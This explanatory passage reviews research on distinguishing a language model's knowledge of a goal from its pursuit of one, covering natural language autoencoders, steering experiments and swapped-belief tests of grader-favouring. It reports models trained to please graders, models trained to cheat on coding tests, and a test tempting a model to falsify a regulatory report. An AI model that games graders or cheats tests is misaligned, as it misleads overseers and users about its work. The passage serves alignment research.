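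Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' *natural language autoencoder* doesn't need a question. One language model, V, turns a list of activations h into a short text z, and a second, R, tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone. Training reduces the average error

‖h − R(z)‖²

so V learns to write whatever helps R most. With this tool, AI agents could find the root cause of the original reward-model pleaser's behaviour without seeing its training data. The texts described its odd habits as known reward-model biases and sometimes named the Oxford study. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general data found features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but nothing for the idea that joined them.

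However, an agent wins this audit by establishing that the model *knows* its biases are a documented phenomenon. It can do this by finding the Oxford documents, which a facts-only copy would also have read. Agents that could search only the first-stage data often found these documents almost immediately. Success therefore shows that the model has the relevant knowledge and behaves consistently with it, but the link between the two is still an inference.

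The training objective does little to make V describe that link correctly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the objective doesn't penalise a false claim that leads to the same reconstruction as a true one. If R produces the same activations from "knows what reward models like" and "wants to please reward models", V can write either without affecting the reconstruction error.

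*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) presents harder tests of whether the texts reveal hidden knowledge, a silent fabrication, or that a hint misled the model. The hint test is closest to the distinction needed here, because a hint can mislead a model only if the model uses it. But it tests whether the model used a piece of information, not what the model was trying to achieve. Bazzani and Mossing also found that long training can worsen performance on some of their tests.

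In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a belief about reward. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number, though without the formula it always gave an odd one. The researchers took the text that V had written about the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty" and used R to turn the edit into a steering vector. Adding this vector at a single token made odd answers more common, and a random vector had less effect.

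This suggests that Opus was acting on its belief about the reward. But the user also wanted odd numbers, so any edit that made the model disregard the formula would have had a similar effect. The model may also have taken the formula as a sign of what the developer wanted, and given even numbers out of obedience. The behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

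### Opposed beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues designed their experiment to deal with this confusion between what a grader rewards and what other people want. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law favors a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law and adopted the style. So teaching a model what one party wants and checking whether it complied didn't show whom it was trying to please.

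That is why the two copies in their promise-keeping test each learned opposed preferences for the grader and the leadership. The researchers used the same design for coding styles. In one copy, for example, the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and users like ordinary loops. In the other, the grader likes loops and users like comprehensions. If R is the share of answers with comprehensions, the measure is

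gap = R(grader likes comprehensions, users like loops) − R(grader likes loops, users like comprehensions)

A model scores 1 if it always follows the grader, −1 if it always follows users, and 0 if it always writes comprehensions out of habit. This is like swapping the cheese and the water to see which one the mouse follows. The swap changes what the model believes but not what it aims for, so the side it takes shows its aim. The documents describe what each party rewards but not how an AI system responds, because the model might otherwise just imitate that response.

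The researchers checked the method on three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy favoured the party it had been trained to please. The grader-pleasing copy favoured graders over users by 81 percentage points. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing copy slightly favoured graders. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training and to the original model's tendency to favour graders.

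This check comes closest to testing whether a method can tell knowing about a goal from pursuing it. The three copies read the same documents about what each party wants, so they should know much the same things, but they differ in whom they learned to please. The measure usually identified the planted aims, though these may be shallow because each came from a small amount of training.

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four versions of o3 from one training run without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairings of four parties and two directions of the swap. The fourth party was EU law, which they expected to matter least. On average over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided with the grader more, while gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. In a test that tempted the model to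 falsify a regulatory report, the gap was small for the early version and large for the late version, as in the promise-keeping test.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models to cheat on coding tests, and these models also moved towards the grader. The average gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in a version of Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the training had probably taught them something beyond a few ways to cheat.

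A gap near zero is harder to interpret, because models sometimes failed to recall the new facts during a task. The method also assumes that the documents changed the model's beliefs without changing its aims. Since it uses only behaviour, it doesn't show where in the network the aim is.

The evidence from activations is less direct. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. In a shorter account of their study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) classify both as results about awareness of the grader, not direct measurements of reward-seeking.

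None of these benchmarks tests whether an activation tool can distinguish knowing about a goal from having it, but the three planted copies of gpt-oss-120b could. Used with both versions of the documents, they vary the belief and the aim separately, as the two-by-two test requires. A feature for "the grader likes comprehensions" should change when the documents are swapped but stay about the same across the three copies. A feature for "please the grader" should be active only in the grader-pleasing copy, whichever style the grader likes. An oracle that reported a wish to please the grader in all three copies would be misreporting knowledge as a goal.
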